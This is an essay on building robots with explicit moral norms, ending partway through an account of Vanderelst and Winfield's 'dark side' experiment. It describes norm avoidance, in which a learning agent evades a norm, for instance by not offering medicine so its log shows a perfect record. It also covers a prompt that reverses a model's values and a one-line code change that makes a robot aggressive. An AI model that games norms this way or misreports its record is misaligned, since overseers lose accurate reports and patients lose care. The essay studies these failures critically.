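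Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This 'Ethical Trap' is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, think it was misleading to suggest that this robot made ethical decisions at all. (Winfield (2014) had said on his blog that he was not claiming it was ethical "in any formal sense".) They had this robot in mind when they called for more capability rather than more ethics. They have a point, since a faster robot would have had time for both rescues, and even this one managed both three times.

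But A could have done better with the same motors and sensors. If it had picked one proxy at random and stuck to that choice, it would probably have saved that proxy in nearly every run, since it never failed when there was only one to save. This fix needs hardly any moral theory, though someone still has to decide that picking at random is a fair way to choose whom to save.

### Two obligations and a contradiction

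Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, shows why such conflicts are awkward for a robot that reasons formally. O(p) means "it ought to be that p". In the standard system, if p guarantees q, then O(p) implies O(q). Also, O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true. Let h stand for "A saves H" and k for "A saves H2".

1. O(h)
2. O(k)
3. h → ¬k in every possible outcome, because saving H leaves no time for H2
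4. O(¬k), from 1 and 3
5. O(k) and O(¬k), from 2 and 4, which the system rules out

A robot that reasoned this way would be worse off than A. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could derive an obligation to push both proxies into the hole as easily as an obligation to save one.

One solution is to rank the norms, so that when two conflict the robot breaks the lower-ranked one. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe ETHAN, a system tested on scenarios with unmanned aircraft. Each candidate plan is labelled with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or "do not collide with aircraft". ETHAN then orders the plans by how bad those violations are in the context and picks the least bad, so it can choose a plan even when every option violates a principle.

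However, somebody has to supply the ranking, and a strict ranking lets the smallest breach of a higher norm outweigh any breach of a lower one. Robot A's rule puts humans strictly above robots, so A would drive into the hole to reduce a human's danger from 5 to 4. That may be fine for a toy robot but not for an ambulance. Ranking the norms also doesn't resolve A's dilemma, because both of A's obligations come from the same norm.

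Weighting norms avoids the harshness of a strict ranking, but opposing norms can then cancel each other out. Sermanet and colleagues open their paper with Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which the robot Speedy circles a pool of fuel because it has orders to fetch some but senses danger there. Asimov's laws rank obedience above self-preservation, so a strict ranking would have sent Speedy in. But in the story, a human gives the order casually and Speedy's makers have strengthened its sense of self-preservation, so the two balance. The Bristol robot was similar. It had a mathematical "pull" towards its goal and a stronger one towards any robot in danger.

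The other way to avoid the contradiction is to use defeasible rules, which hold by default but allow exceptions. "Save anyone in danger" becomes "normally, save anyone in danger". The logic doesn't allow both conflicting conclusions, and it withdraws the obligation when a stronger reason defeats it. But one new fact can cancel a conclusion, so a proof that the robot acts well on what it knows may not hold once it learns something else. Ties are also a problem, because a cautious version of the logic concludes neither O(h) nor O(k), which gives A no reason to move, while a bolder version picks one arbitrarily.

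### The surgeon that may not cut

Norms can also fail by leaving out an exception. Sermanet and colleagues imagine a robot that interprets Asimov's first law literally and refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it "may not injure a human being". Nobody writing such a law would intend to ban surgery. The same law also forbids the robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so without an exception for surgery, its two requirements conflict when a patient would die without the operation.

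Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give a more everyday example. A couple are drinking at home when an argument turns violent. The woman runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. Formosa and Ryan reply that this "dumb" car can't consider the ethical issues, whereas an artificial moral agent could try to judge what is right.

The lock in the example is a fixed rule, so the case counts first against machines without norms. But a car with the explicit norm "never let a drunk person drive" would strand her too. To do better, the car would need another norm about danger to life and a way to find out that she was in danger, and many drunk drivers would lie to it about being in danger.

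Sermanet and colleagues have a procedure for finding such gaps automatically. A language model generates a situation that breaks a rule, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats this until it can't find another. They found that after ten rounds the rules tend to be quite general and wordy. In the surgery case, the amendment adds the idea of minimising harm, which lets the robot operate. But it also permits the robot to cut people open whenever it predicts that this will do less harm than leaving them alone, so the robot now depends more on its predictions.

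### Sound norms and mistaken facts

Those predictions may be wrong. Arkin's governor for armed robots rules out any strike that would break the laws of war, then looks for the attack that would do the least damage to bystanders. Dennis and Fisher point out that Arkin's team assumed the robot could identify its targets accurately "despite the fog of war", and that the team's case studies supplied the necessary information in advance. If such a robot mistook a farmer with a hoe for a soldier with a rifle, its governor could apply every norm correctly and still approve the shot.

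The Bristol robot assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. This worked because H nearly did, and because A corrected its predictions twice a second. But the robot would have needlessly got in the way of a person who had seen the hole and was about to turn.

A mistake in the other direction would be much worse. If A wrongly predicted that the human would fall in, whatever A did, it would rate her as "equally safe" under every move because the predicted outcome would always be the same. A would then choose whatever was safe for itself and carry on to its goal.

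Simulation is also of little use when the danger isn't physical. Dennis and Fisher doubt that it can establish risks to a person's free will, and suggest that the robot may need to gather more information. For example, a home-support robot might check that a smoker knows the risks and then let him smoke.

### Are consistent machines better moral reasoners?

Some machine ethicists hope that robots will turn out to be morally better than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote the computer scientist James Gips, who suggested in 1994 that a robot could live as a moral saint, and the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who would like humanity to "exit the stage" and leave the planet to machines. Arkin's hope is more modest: robot soldiers would not rape or pillage. The argument behind these hopes runs as follows:

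1. People often make bad moral decisions because they are biased, emotional or tired.
2. A robot that applied explicit norms would be impartial and would make the same choice every time.
3. So such a robot would make better moral decisions than people do.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that consistency benefits the public only if we already know the moral truths, and we don't. Suppose a triage robot has the norm "treat first whoever reports the most pain". It applies this norm without favouritism or fatigue, so it always sends stroke patients who can't speak to the back of the queue, on every shift and in every hospital that uses it. Nurses may overlook just as many patients in total, but they overlook different ones, so the next nurse may notice a patient the last one missed.

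Formosa and Ryan reply that the argument doesn't depend on moral truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks. It requires only that taking moral considerations into account before a life-and-death decision is better than not doing so. They are right that van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask for too much, since people can recognise that the triage norm is bad, or agree with Arkin that soldiers should not rape, without any theory of moral truth. However, even a robot soldier with no moral norms wouldn't rape anyone, because it has no desire to. Arkin's example may therefore be a reason to prefer robots to human soldiers, but it is not a reason to give the robots explicit norms.

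Premise 2 is also doubtful, because a robot can behave inconsistently even when its norm stays the same. The Bristol robot faced almost the same situation 33 times with the same rule. It saved neither proxy, one or both, depending on tiny differences in where and when the robot and the proxies started.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that emotions may be a necessary part of moral judgment, and that people might lose their moral skills if machines made their decisions. Formosa and Ryan answer that engineers can code functional equivalents of emotions such as guilt, and that people would still get plenty of moral practice with one another. The loss of skills is a serious worry, but it would arise even if robots reasoned well, so it isn't evidence that they would reason badly.

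### Robots that avoid their norms

Robots that learn can get around a sound norm without breaking it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the actions that earn the most. Designers can make it respect norms by reducing the reward for each violation. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) adds a supervising module that determines whether a norm applies in the circumstances, since many norms have exceptions.

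While developing this system, Alcaraz identified a problem that he calls *norm avoidance*. He compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. An agent that loses points for violating a norm can avoid the loss either by complying or by making sure the norm never applies.

Suppose the robot that reminds patients to take their medicine learned in this way. It loses points for disturbing the doctor, and many more for failing to report that a confused patient has refused a drug. It could learn to stop offering drugs to patients who tend to refuse them, because if it makes no offer, there is no refusal to report. Its log would then show a perfect record. The designers could add a norm requiring it to offer every drug on time, but the robot might then learn to offer drugs while the patient is asleep.

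Avoiding a norm isn't always wrong. A driver who takes the back roads to escape a motorway toll hasn't cheated anyone. Alcaraz's test settings reflect this by varying whether the agent or something else makes the norm inapplicable, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that would make the norm inapplicable anyway. An agent pursuing that second goal may make the norm inapplicable as a side effect, without trying to evade it. Alcaraz also proposes ways to reduce the behaviour in training.

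A robot that simply applies a fixed rule, like the Andersons' prototype, has no reward to maximize and so no incentive to avoid its norms. A robot that learns from reward may avoid its norms even when they are good, so detecting the avoidance requires checking what the robot has stopped doing as well as reading the norms.

### Do norm-free robots do any better?

Defenders of explicit norms can reply that a robot without norms meets the same situations and fails in them, with no sign that anything moral was at stake. The rescue experiment supports the claim that such a robot would fail. Without an ethical layer, the robot would have driven on towards its goal and presumably let both proxies fall in every run. With the layer, it failed in 14 of 33 runs, which is poor but much better than failing in all 33.

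A robot that follows explicit norms will flag a dilemma only if its designers build it to do so. The Bristol robot didn't flag its dilemma. It dithered, turned round and went on to its goal, and Winfield says that it could not have justified its decisions afterwards. ETHAN's plans, by contrast, are labelled with the principles they violate, so an overseer could see which rule the chosen plan broke.

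Robots without explicit norms can also raise some alarms, for instance by calling for help when a sensor reading looks odd, but they can't report that two duties conflict because they don't represent any duties.

The comparison also leaves out the option of giving the job to a person. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, sees some benefit in trying to build robots capable of ethical behaviour. But with current technology, she thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. If a person could do the job well, the fact that a robot with norms would do it less badly than a robot without them is a weak reason to use the robot.

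### Tests of robot constitutions

More recently, Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested robot constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, which they built from edited pictures of homes and offices, hospital injury reports and dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. One part of the benchmark's evaluation set has 1,311 instructions for robots in pictured scenes, such as an order for a recycling robot to ignore a nearby child and crush the rubbish.

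The rules that matched human judgments 84.3% of the time were generated, and they did better than both human-written rules and no rules. However, the researchers asked the model whether an instruction was undesirable when it had no constitution, and whether the instruction violated the constitution when it had one. This change of question could explain some of the difference between the generated rules and no rules.

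This problem doesn't affect the results for amended rules, because the model had a constitution both before and after the amendments. Automatic amendments removed more than a third of the errors under one set of rules, which suggests that gaps in the wording caused many of those errors. Conflicts between rules also seem to matter, since the best-matching constitutions came from a procedure that adds a rule only if the existing rules don't already cover it or conflict with it.

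The researchers also told a model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution if it had one. This reversal affected the model less when its constitution was long and detailed than when it was short. A very short rule, like "do what's best for humanity", leaves most decisions to the model's own values, whereas a detailed constitution seems to settle some of them.

Written rules can help with flagging too. Given the context of a robot chef and an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on, Gemini 1.5 Pro classed the instruction as a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards and proposed turning off the stove first. A supervisor could check that answer in seconds, although the citation doesn't prove that the rule produced the verdict.

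Results on later versions of the benchmark are less encouraging. ASIMOV-2.0 added video and tests of physical constraints, such as a particular robot's force limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced it, reports that models perform differently on text than on images and video, have trouble keeping within a given robot's physical limits, and typically do worse when they are smaller or have less computing time. These findings matter for robots, which have to rely on what their cameras show and often have to decide quickly.

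*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that in those tests no major model had a violation rate below 30% when it had to handle the body's limits, physics and visual input together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so current ones may do better. Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

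A 30% violation rate points to a problem that the older prototypes did not have. A language model can break a sound, clearly written norm that plainly covers the case, whereas the Bristol robot's code always applied its rule, even when the result was useless. Engineers would do better to build numerical limits, such as the maximum force of a grip, into the hardware than to write them in a prompt. Written norms are more useful for rules that no guard or sensor can enforce.

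## Whether a robot that states moral reasons is reasoning morally

Some critics would deny that a robot was reasoning morally even if it passed every safety test and could explain each of its choices in moral terms. One objection is that machines lack something moral reasoning requires, such as feelings or the ability to act for a reason. Another is that the mere appearance of moral reasoning does harm, because people come to trust the machine too much or blame it for what its makers did.

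These complaints are independent. People could blame a robot with real moral understanding for its manufacturer's mistakes, and a robot with no such understanding would mislead nobody if everyone knew it had none.

### Killing for the right reasons

The best-known argument that machines lack something comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), by the philosopher John Danaher, summarises a paper in which Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser complain that the existing objections to such weapons are mostly contingent. For example, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots says the weapons would not comply with the laws of war, but a better weapon might. Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that applied even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person.

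One of their objections is that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules for a computer to apply. Even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that rules of conduct always need exceptions. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a machine that learns from cases, and a short list of rules might still be good enough for a narrow job. Their other objection applies even if the machine gets every case right:

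1. Anyone who takes a life in war ought to do so for the right reasons, meaning the considerations that justify the killing.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs some attitude towards it, such as a belief and a desire, or at least a sense that it counts in favour of the action.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So it is objectionable to let a machine decide to kill, even if it kills only the people whom a good soldier would have killed.

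They support premise 1 with two imaginary soldiers, a racist and a sociopath. Both obey the laws of war, but most of us would be uneasy about sending either to fight. Armies do recruit some sociopaths, because it is hard to screen them out. Purves and his co-authors think there is still an important difference between expecting a few to get through and adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them.

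The example of the racist gives their case little support. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers are not ideal either, and that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The racist is disturbing because he hates the people he kills, which a machine does not. The sociopath is more like a machine, but it is hard to imagine him without suspecting that he would break the rules when nobody was watching, and that suspicion may explain some of the unease.

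Purves and his co-authors regard their argument as a serious reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The argument also mainly concerns life-and-death decisions. A patient whose robot handles her vitamins sensibly has little cause to mind that it has no attitudes towards her, just as the customers of Kant's shopkeeper have little cause to mind his motives when his prices are fair.

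### Moral zombies

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that what machines lack is feeling. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the vulnerable, or betray and insult people, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the jobs they do, and that neither can be a moral agent:

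1. To understand what it means to inflict pain, an agent must know from experience what pain is like.
2. Algorithms feel nothing.
3. So algorithms lack the understanding that moral responsibility requires.
4. Something that feels nothing cannot value anything, and something that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The woman's aching arms are not a *reason* for the robot, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea what aching arms feel like. It is only following an instruction. Véliz concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are really one category, because an agent must be able to feel in order to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

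Véliz admits that she cannot prove premise 2, but notes that she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing either. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms are sentient, which seems fair.

Premise 1 is more doubtful. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still learn that it is wrong to hurt others. They have felt fear and grief, so they don't refute the broader view that moral understanding requires feelings of some kind. But they suggest that a person's understanding can go well beyond what that person has felt, and it is hard to say what the limit is.

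Véliz also says that you cannot *persuade* an algorithm with good reasons and can only programme it. This is no longer a good description of how machines behave, since language models can now change their answers when given an argument. However, bad arguments sometimes work too, and a changed answer is no evidence that the model cares about anything. Her claim about caring still stands, but responding to arguments no longer distinguishes people from machines as clearly as it did in 2021.

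The Andersons' medical adviser bears on whether to merge Moor's two categories. It weighed harm against autonomy and reached sensible verdicts without feeling anything. Véliz could say that it didn't really identify an ethical problem. At best, values in such a machine are what she calls items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their weight. That describes the Andersons' program accurately, but it is a criticism only if somebody claimed that the program was more than that.

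### Purposes and a life of one's own

Some critics focus on where a machine's purposes come from. Véliz describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by looking for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. Such an algorithm cannot assess whether its goal is worth pursuing.

A machine with explicit norms might do better, since it could refuse the job if one of its norms forbade exploiting the poor. Sison and Redín (2021) would object that the norm is one more instruction from outside. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, they say that an explicit ethical agent chooses only the means to a goal that people have set, and that it is "purely accidental" that its algorithm expresses ethical rules rather than mechanical ones. They also reject Moor's comparison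 with chess. The aim of chess, winning the game, is separate from the player, whereas the aim in Aristotle's ethics is partly to be a good person. On their view, a machine that is competent in one domain, such as chess or medicine, would not qualify as a moral agent, because moral agency covers the whole of life.

People also get their first values from outside, mostly from their parents, but as adults they can revise them. Sison and Redín are right that a robot with fixed norms cannot do this. Most defenders are glad that it can't. Rosas, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks robots should never be free, as people are, to set morality aside for selfish reasons.

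Sison and Redín also object to the idea that a machine can act *from* ethics. We can ask whether a politician gave money to a beggar out of kindness or for the photograph. They think the question makes no sense for a machine that can never depart from its algorithm. But changing the norm would still change what a robot does if it applies the norm, and not if it only looks up times in a table. This test gives the word "from" a clear meaning, though it doesn't reveal any motive.

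The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2021 that machines lack moral authority. On his view, the force of a moral judgment depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. Suppose a woman who nursed her dying father tells a friend that it is time to stop treatment. Her experience gives the friend a reason to listen that the friend would not have if a robot said the same thing.

Sparrow's argument is convincing about advice between friends, but less convincing about triage, where patients mostly want the same rule to apply to everyone, whatever the nurse's life story. A judge's authority also comes more from the office and the law than from anything the judge has suffered. The argument is therefore a good reason not to ask a robot whether to forgive your brother, but a weaker reason to keep norms out of a robot that hands out medicine.

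### What the defenders actually claim

The Andersons accept much of this. In their part of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, they say their machines lack the qualities that let us hold people morally responsible, and so are not full ethical agents. They think this is a good feature, and ask only that the machine behave in an ethically responsible way.

They also doubt that feelings are necessary for behaving well, since people often behave badly because their feelings carry them away. They would rather have a robot that follows a principle and has no emotions. The robot must still recognise the feelings of the people around it and take them into account.

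On this view, the arguments about reasons and sentience can be correct without giving anyone a reason to stop building the machines. They would count against the claims that robots deserve praise or could replace people as moral beings, but the Andersons make neither claim.

Ben Byford goes further and argues from outward behaviour. He borrows from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Byford says that if a machine exhibits ethical decision-making, it makes little difference whether it understands morality at all, because we "come to the same outcome either way". He regards the remaining dispute as semantic.

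But nobody can observe all of a robot's outcomes in advance. Two robots might behave identically in a thousand trials and differently in the next, because one was responding to the patient's distress and the other to the time of day. To predict a robot, an engineer needs to know what it responds to, which is one reason some researchers prefer accountable design to imitation as a test. This is no reason to demand sentience, because the engineer can find out what the robot responds to without settling whether it feels anything.

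### Could a moral machine get stuck?

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* takes a different route, through the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run for ever. This is the *halting problem*. The essay applies it to machines that have inferred their values from data:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation, and in time.
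2. Because of the halting problem, no checking program can guarantee that such a machine will reach one.
3. So such a machine is not a moral agent.

The essay's example is a military drone that has decided to strike an airbase. Civilians suddenly gather near the target, perhaps as human shields. The drone starts to reconsider, but if its calculation never ends, it will carry out its earlier decision without having decided whether to strike with civilians present.

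Turing's result doesn't force anyone to design a drone this badly. The theorem rules out a checker that works for *all* programs, but engineers can often prove that a particular program stops. The Bristol robot scored about 30 moves and then stopped. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of calculations for each output. For any other machine, the engineers could add a timer and a default action, such as aborting the strike if two seconds pass without a new decision. Choosing whether to abort or strike by default is a moral decision, but the drone's builders can make it beforehand.

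The argument also isn't specific to morality. If it worked, it would work equally well for a machine that had to find a good chess move or a route to the airport. It would apply to hand-coded norms too, although the essay leaves those open. It also sets a standard for machines that people don't meet. The essay assumes that a human operator would always decide, but people sometimes freeze in an emergency.

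### Linguistic Trojan horses

The complaint about appearances starts with the words used to describe machines. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and a prominent spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, warned that some terms are linguistic Trojan horses. They "smuggle in a rich interconnected web of human concepts" that are not part of how a computer works. Once readers accept that a machine "decides", they may also accept that it deliberated, and perhaps that it could have done otherwise. Véliz shows how hard it is to avoid such terms. Even Sparrow, who denies that autonomous weapons are morally responsible, has written that they can choose their own targets.

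Van Wynsberghe and Robbins apply the warning to the word "moral". They say that calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them or has feelings. This could make the robot more desirable and so more profitable, but it would draw the user into a one-sided and deceptive relationship.

Formosa and Ryan reply that a robot, like an actor, can pretend to have emotions without deceiving anyone in a morally troubling way if we know at some level that it is pretending. They make an exception for young children, who may need supervision or limits on their use of such robots. But a confused patient at home, unlike a theatre audience, may not know that the emotions are pretended, so the exception should probably also cover many of the people for whom companies are designing care robots. The Andersons similarly say that it is wrong to try to fool very young, elderly or disabled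 people into thinking that a robot has feelings for them.

None of this is an objection to the norms themselves. A company could store explicit norms in a robot and market it as a medicine dispenser with adjustable rules. Fabio Fossa, who also thinks the wrong words have hindered the debate, draws a similar conclusion. He wants people to discuss how "agency" and "morality" change meaning when applied to machines, so that they expect the right things of machines. He describes what machine ethicists could build as autonomous *tools* that satisfy our moral expectations, not as equals of human moral agents.

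Amanda Sharkey also objects to the misuse of "ethical", but a new label would not satisfy her, because she wants people to keep making the decisions that require moral competence. A misleading label does add to the danger, because people can more easily hand a decision to an "ethical robot" than to a dispenser.

Over-trust would also weaken the usual safeguard, a human supervisor. Byford cites research on self-driving cars concluding that it may be "overly optimistic" to expect people to remain alert during a ride. He infers that it might be safer never to hand control back to the passenger. But the same finding is a problem for any robot that relies on a human to catch its moral mistakes, and fluent moral explanations from the robot may make its supervisor even less watchful.

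### Blaming the robot

People do seem willing to blame robots. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, had 30 students sit on a sofa opposite Immanuel, a robot that consisted only of a head. Immanuel told each of them four stories about robot "colleagues" in a moral dilemma:

- A household robot could lie to an elderly man, telling him that someone would send it to the junkyard unless he took more exercise.
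- A robot in a coal mine could redirect a runaway train, killing one miner to save four.
- A shopping robot had received ten euros too much in change and could give the money to an orphanage, though the cashier would have to make up the loss.
- A babysitting robot could let a child watch a film that the parent had forbidden.

The colleague took the action in two of the stories and did not in the other two. The students said whether the choice was wrong and rated the robot's blame on an 11-point scale. Robots that chose as a utilitarian would, by adding up good and bad consequences, received the most blame across several dilemmas, with the clearest difference in the everyday ones. This is awkward for designers because utilitarian sums are among the easier norms to program.

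The experiment is weak evidence that people blame robots *instead of* their makers. The sample was small and young, and Wächter and Lindner made the robots seem autonomous so that they would seem blameworthy. The students rated how much blame the robot deserved, so their ratings can't show whether they blamed anyone else less.

Wächter and Lindner describe an earlier study that comes closer. People worked with a robot on a manufacturing task, and when the robot was more autonomous, they blamed it more and blamed themselves and their human teammates less. The study was about autonomy, not moral norms, but if a robot's moral talk makes it seem more autonomous, the same shift in blame could follow.

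A robot's appearance can also affect how people judge its decisions. In an online study by Malle and colleagues, participants blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving a runaway train on its course than for redirecting it, but they blamed a human or a humanoid robot more for redirecting it. Designers could therefore change how people judge a robot's decision without changing its moral code.

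### When nobody is to blame

Blaming a robot is a mistake if somebody else is responsible. Sparrow argued in 2007 that with autonomous weapons there may be no such person:

1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if someone can be held responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake, the programmers may not have been able to predict it, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.
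3. So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. Formosa and Ryan answer that laws and conventions can fill it. For driverless cars, a government could make manufacturers or owners take full legal responsibility, or require every user to pay a tax or insurance premium to cover the risk to others. They compare an autonomous robot to a dog, whose owner is responsible for what it does without having full control over it. They think responsibility for a robot usually belongs to a network of people rather than one culprit.

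This deals well with compensation but, as Formosa and Ryan acknowledge, less well with what Danaher calls the *retribution gap*, the wish to see a particular person punished. The dog comparison also fits some robots better than others. Owners can train a dog or keep it on a lead, but someone who buys a care robot can rarely do much about its software. That favours putting most of the responsibility on manufacturers, which fits the Andersons' wish to blame the people who designed and built a machine for its unethical behaviour.

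Others think Sparrow's argument gives responsibility too much importance. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept the same just war theory as Sparrow but defend autonomous weapons and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that military robots interpret human expressions of blame and respond appropriately. Since the robots will certainly make mistakes, blame could help to correct them. That might be useful, but it wouldn't make the robot deserve the blame, and a general who had sent it into a crowded market should not escape criticism because the robot responded appropriately to blame.

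Explicit norms don't obviously widen the gap. Premise 2 depends on the weapon being unpredictable, and a robot without moral norms can be unpredictable too. If the mistake came from a written norm, investigators could at least ask who wrote it.

### Stated and operative reasons

A robot's *stated reasons* are the reasons it gives for an action. Its *operative reasons* are the factors that produced the action. When the two differ, people who rely on the stated reasons will misunderstand why the robot acted, whether or not it is conscious.

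Immanuel is an extreme case. It told the students that it had thought a lot about its colleagues' dilemmas, but the researchers had recorded its remarks beforehand, and an experimenter sitting behind each student chose when to play them. The robot did no moral reasoning, yet the students could still have a conversation with it about right and wrong.

Wächter and Lindner's design for an autonomous Immanuel would be much better in this respect. It stores ethical theories as logical formulas, and uses those formulas both to judge possible actions and to work out the reasons in favour of them. If it works as intended, Immanuel's explanations will come from the same formulas as its judgments.

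The question is harder to answer for language models, because a model can produce a moral explanation just because such explanations were common in its training text, even if something else led to its choice. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer more to read. But the model generated that text too, so the chain is also only a stated reason until someone has checked it.

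People's stated moral reasons can also differ from what produced their judgments. According to the social intuitionist model, a theory in moral psychology, intuition produces most of our moral judgments and reasoning plays only a limited part. So a gap between the reasons a robot states and what caused its behavior does not prove that it falls short of human moral reasoning, since the same gap may be typical in people. But we know a good deal about how people make excuses, and much less about how robots' explanations go wrong.

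The way to check is to change the stated reason and see whether the action changes too. Suppose a care robot that runs on a language model doesn't call the doctor about a patient's refusal, and explains that she was clear-headed. Engineers could take 100 such cases and alter each one so that the patient is muddled but everything else stays the same:

share of cases in which the action changes = cases with a different action ÷ all cases altered

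If the robot now calls the doctor in 70 of the 100 cases, the patient's clear-headedness made a difference in those 70. (The numbers are invented.) In the other 30, the robot may have cited her clear-headedness without being influenced by it, or it may have had a second sufficient reason, such as the harmlessness of the drug. The engineers would have to alter both facts together to find out. They should also alter facts that ought not to matter, such as the patient's accent. If the robot calls the doctor more readily for one accent than for another, something its explanations leave out is influencing it.

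An engineer can test a written chain of reasoning the same way, by deleting or reversing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If the engineer reverses the step about the patient's wishes and the robot still reaches the same verdict, that step probably did not influence the verdict.

In Google DeepMind's reversal test, long constitutions held up better than short ones. This is a little evidence that the written rules affected the model's answers and were not just quoted in them. But the test shows an average effect over many cases, so it doesn't establish that any particular explanation the model gave was true.

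The method also helps separate moral competence from performance. A model performs well if it gives the right answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the features that make them right. Suppose that in a triage test the sicker patients happen to have longer case notes. A model that gave priority to patients with longer notes could score very well. Adding some very sick patients with short notes would reveal the problem, but adding more cases like the original ones would only make the score look more reliable.

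### Coded norms and learned judgment

Most of the arguments about what machines lack apply equally to machines with hand-coded norms and machines that learn moral judgment from data. Training a network on a million moral verdicts doesn't obviously give it feelings, a life of its own or the freedom to choose its purposes. Anyone persuaded by Véliz or by Sison and Redín should deny that either kind of machine is a moral agent.

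The objection that morality won't fit into rules is different, because it is mainly a problem for hand-coded norms. The Gradient says, similarly, that the claim that robots cannot appreciate reasons rests on an outdated picture of robots that neglects machine learning. A learned system can pick up distinctions that no programmer wrote down, but Purves and his co-authors would dispute that this amounts to appreciating a reason rather than only reacting to it reliably.

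A robot's operative reasons are harder to identify when it relies on learned judgment than when it follows explicit rules. Anyone can trace an alert from the Andersons' reminder robot back to the rule and the doctor's estimates, though that robot has very little grasp of harm. "Considerable harm" is a number that a doctor typed in, and the robot could not recognise harm if the patient were lying on the floor. A robot that runs on a language model might recognise it at once and say something kind. But its owner would need many experiments to find out what it was responding to, and a lonely patient would be much more likely to think that it cared.

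## The experiment that turned an ethical robot against its user

A robot with sound norms can also do harm if someone tampers with it. In 2014 a radio presenter asked Alan Winfield whether someone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. The answer was clearly yes, but Winfield recalled in his blog post *The Dark side of Ethical Robots* (2016) that he hadn't realised at the time how easy it would be.

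His colleague Dieter Vanderelst then devised an experiment that showed how easy this was. The two described it in a preprint, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), and in a conference paper of the same name (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018). The two versions have the same results but different conclusions.

### Walter and the shell game

Vanderelst and Winfield ask you to imagine playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and you have to guess which. Your robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision and can see through the cups. If Walter is ethical, he points out the correct cup whenever you are about to pick the wrong one.

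The laboratory version used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall, in a 3 by 2.5 m arena. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The correct button brought a reward and the wrong one a penalty. A red Nao stood in for the human and set off towards one of the buttons without knowing which was correct. A blue Nao played Walter, who knew which was correct. Overhead cameras tracked both robots.

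The blue robot had an ethical layer, like the wheeled robot that tried to rescue two proxies from a hole. About once a second, the layer went through three steps:

1. **Generate.** It listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. **Predict.** It worked out from the human's direction of movement which button she was heading for, then simulated where she and the robot would end up after each action. It assumed that the two would stop if they came within half a metre of each other, and that she would go to whichever button the robot pointed to.
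3. **Evaluate.** It scored each predicted outcome and, if the scores differed enough, made the robot take the best action.

### One line of code

The score for each of the two depends on a single number, *d*, which is the final distance in metres from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives a score near 0 at the wrong button, 0.5 at a distance of 25 cm, and nearly 1 from about 75 cm onwards. The layer calculates q for the human and q for the robot, and one line of code then turns them into a total for the action. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote three versions of that line:

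- **Ethical robot:** total = the human's score
- **Competitive robot:** total = the robot's own score
- **Aggressive robot:** total = −(the human's score)

The layer intervenes only if the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2.

To see how this works, suppose the buttons are 1 m apart and the robot starts 0.6 m from each. (Both distances are illustrative.) Anyone who ends up at the wrong button then scores about 0.08, and anyone at the correct one scores about 0.999. If the human is heading for the wrong button, the totals are as follows:

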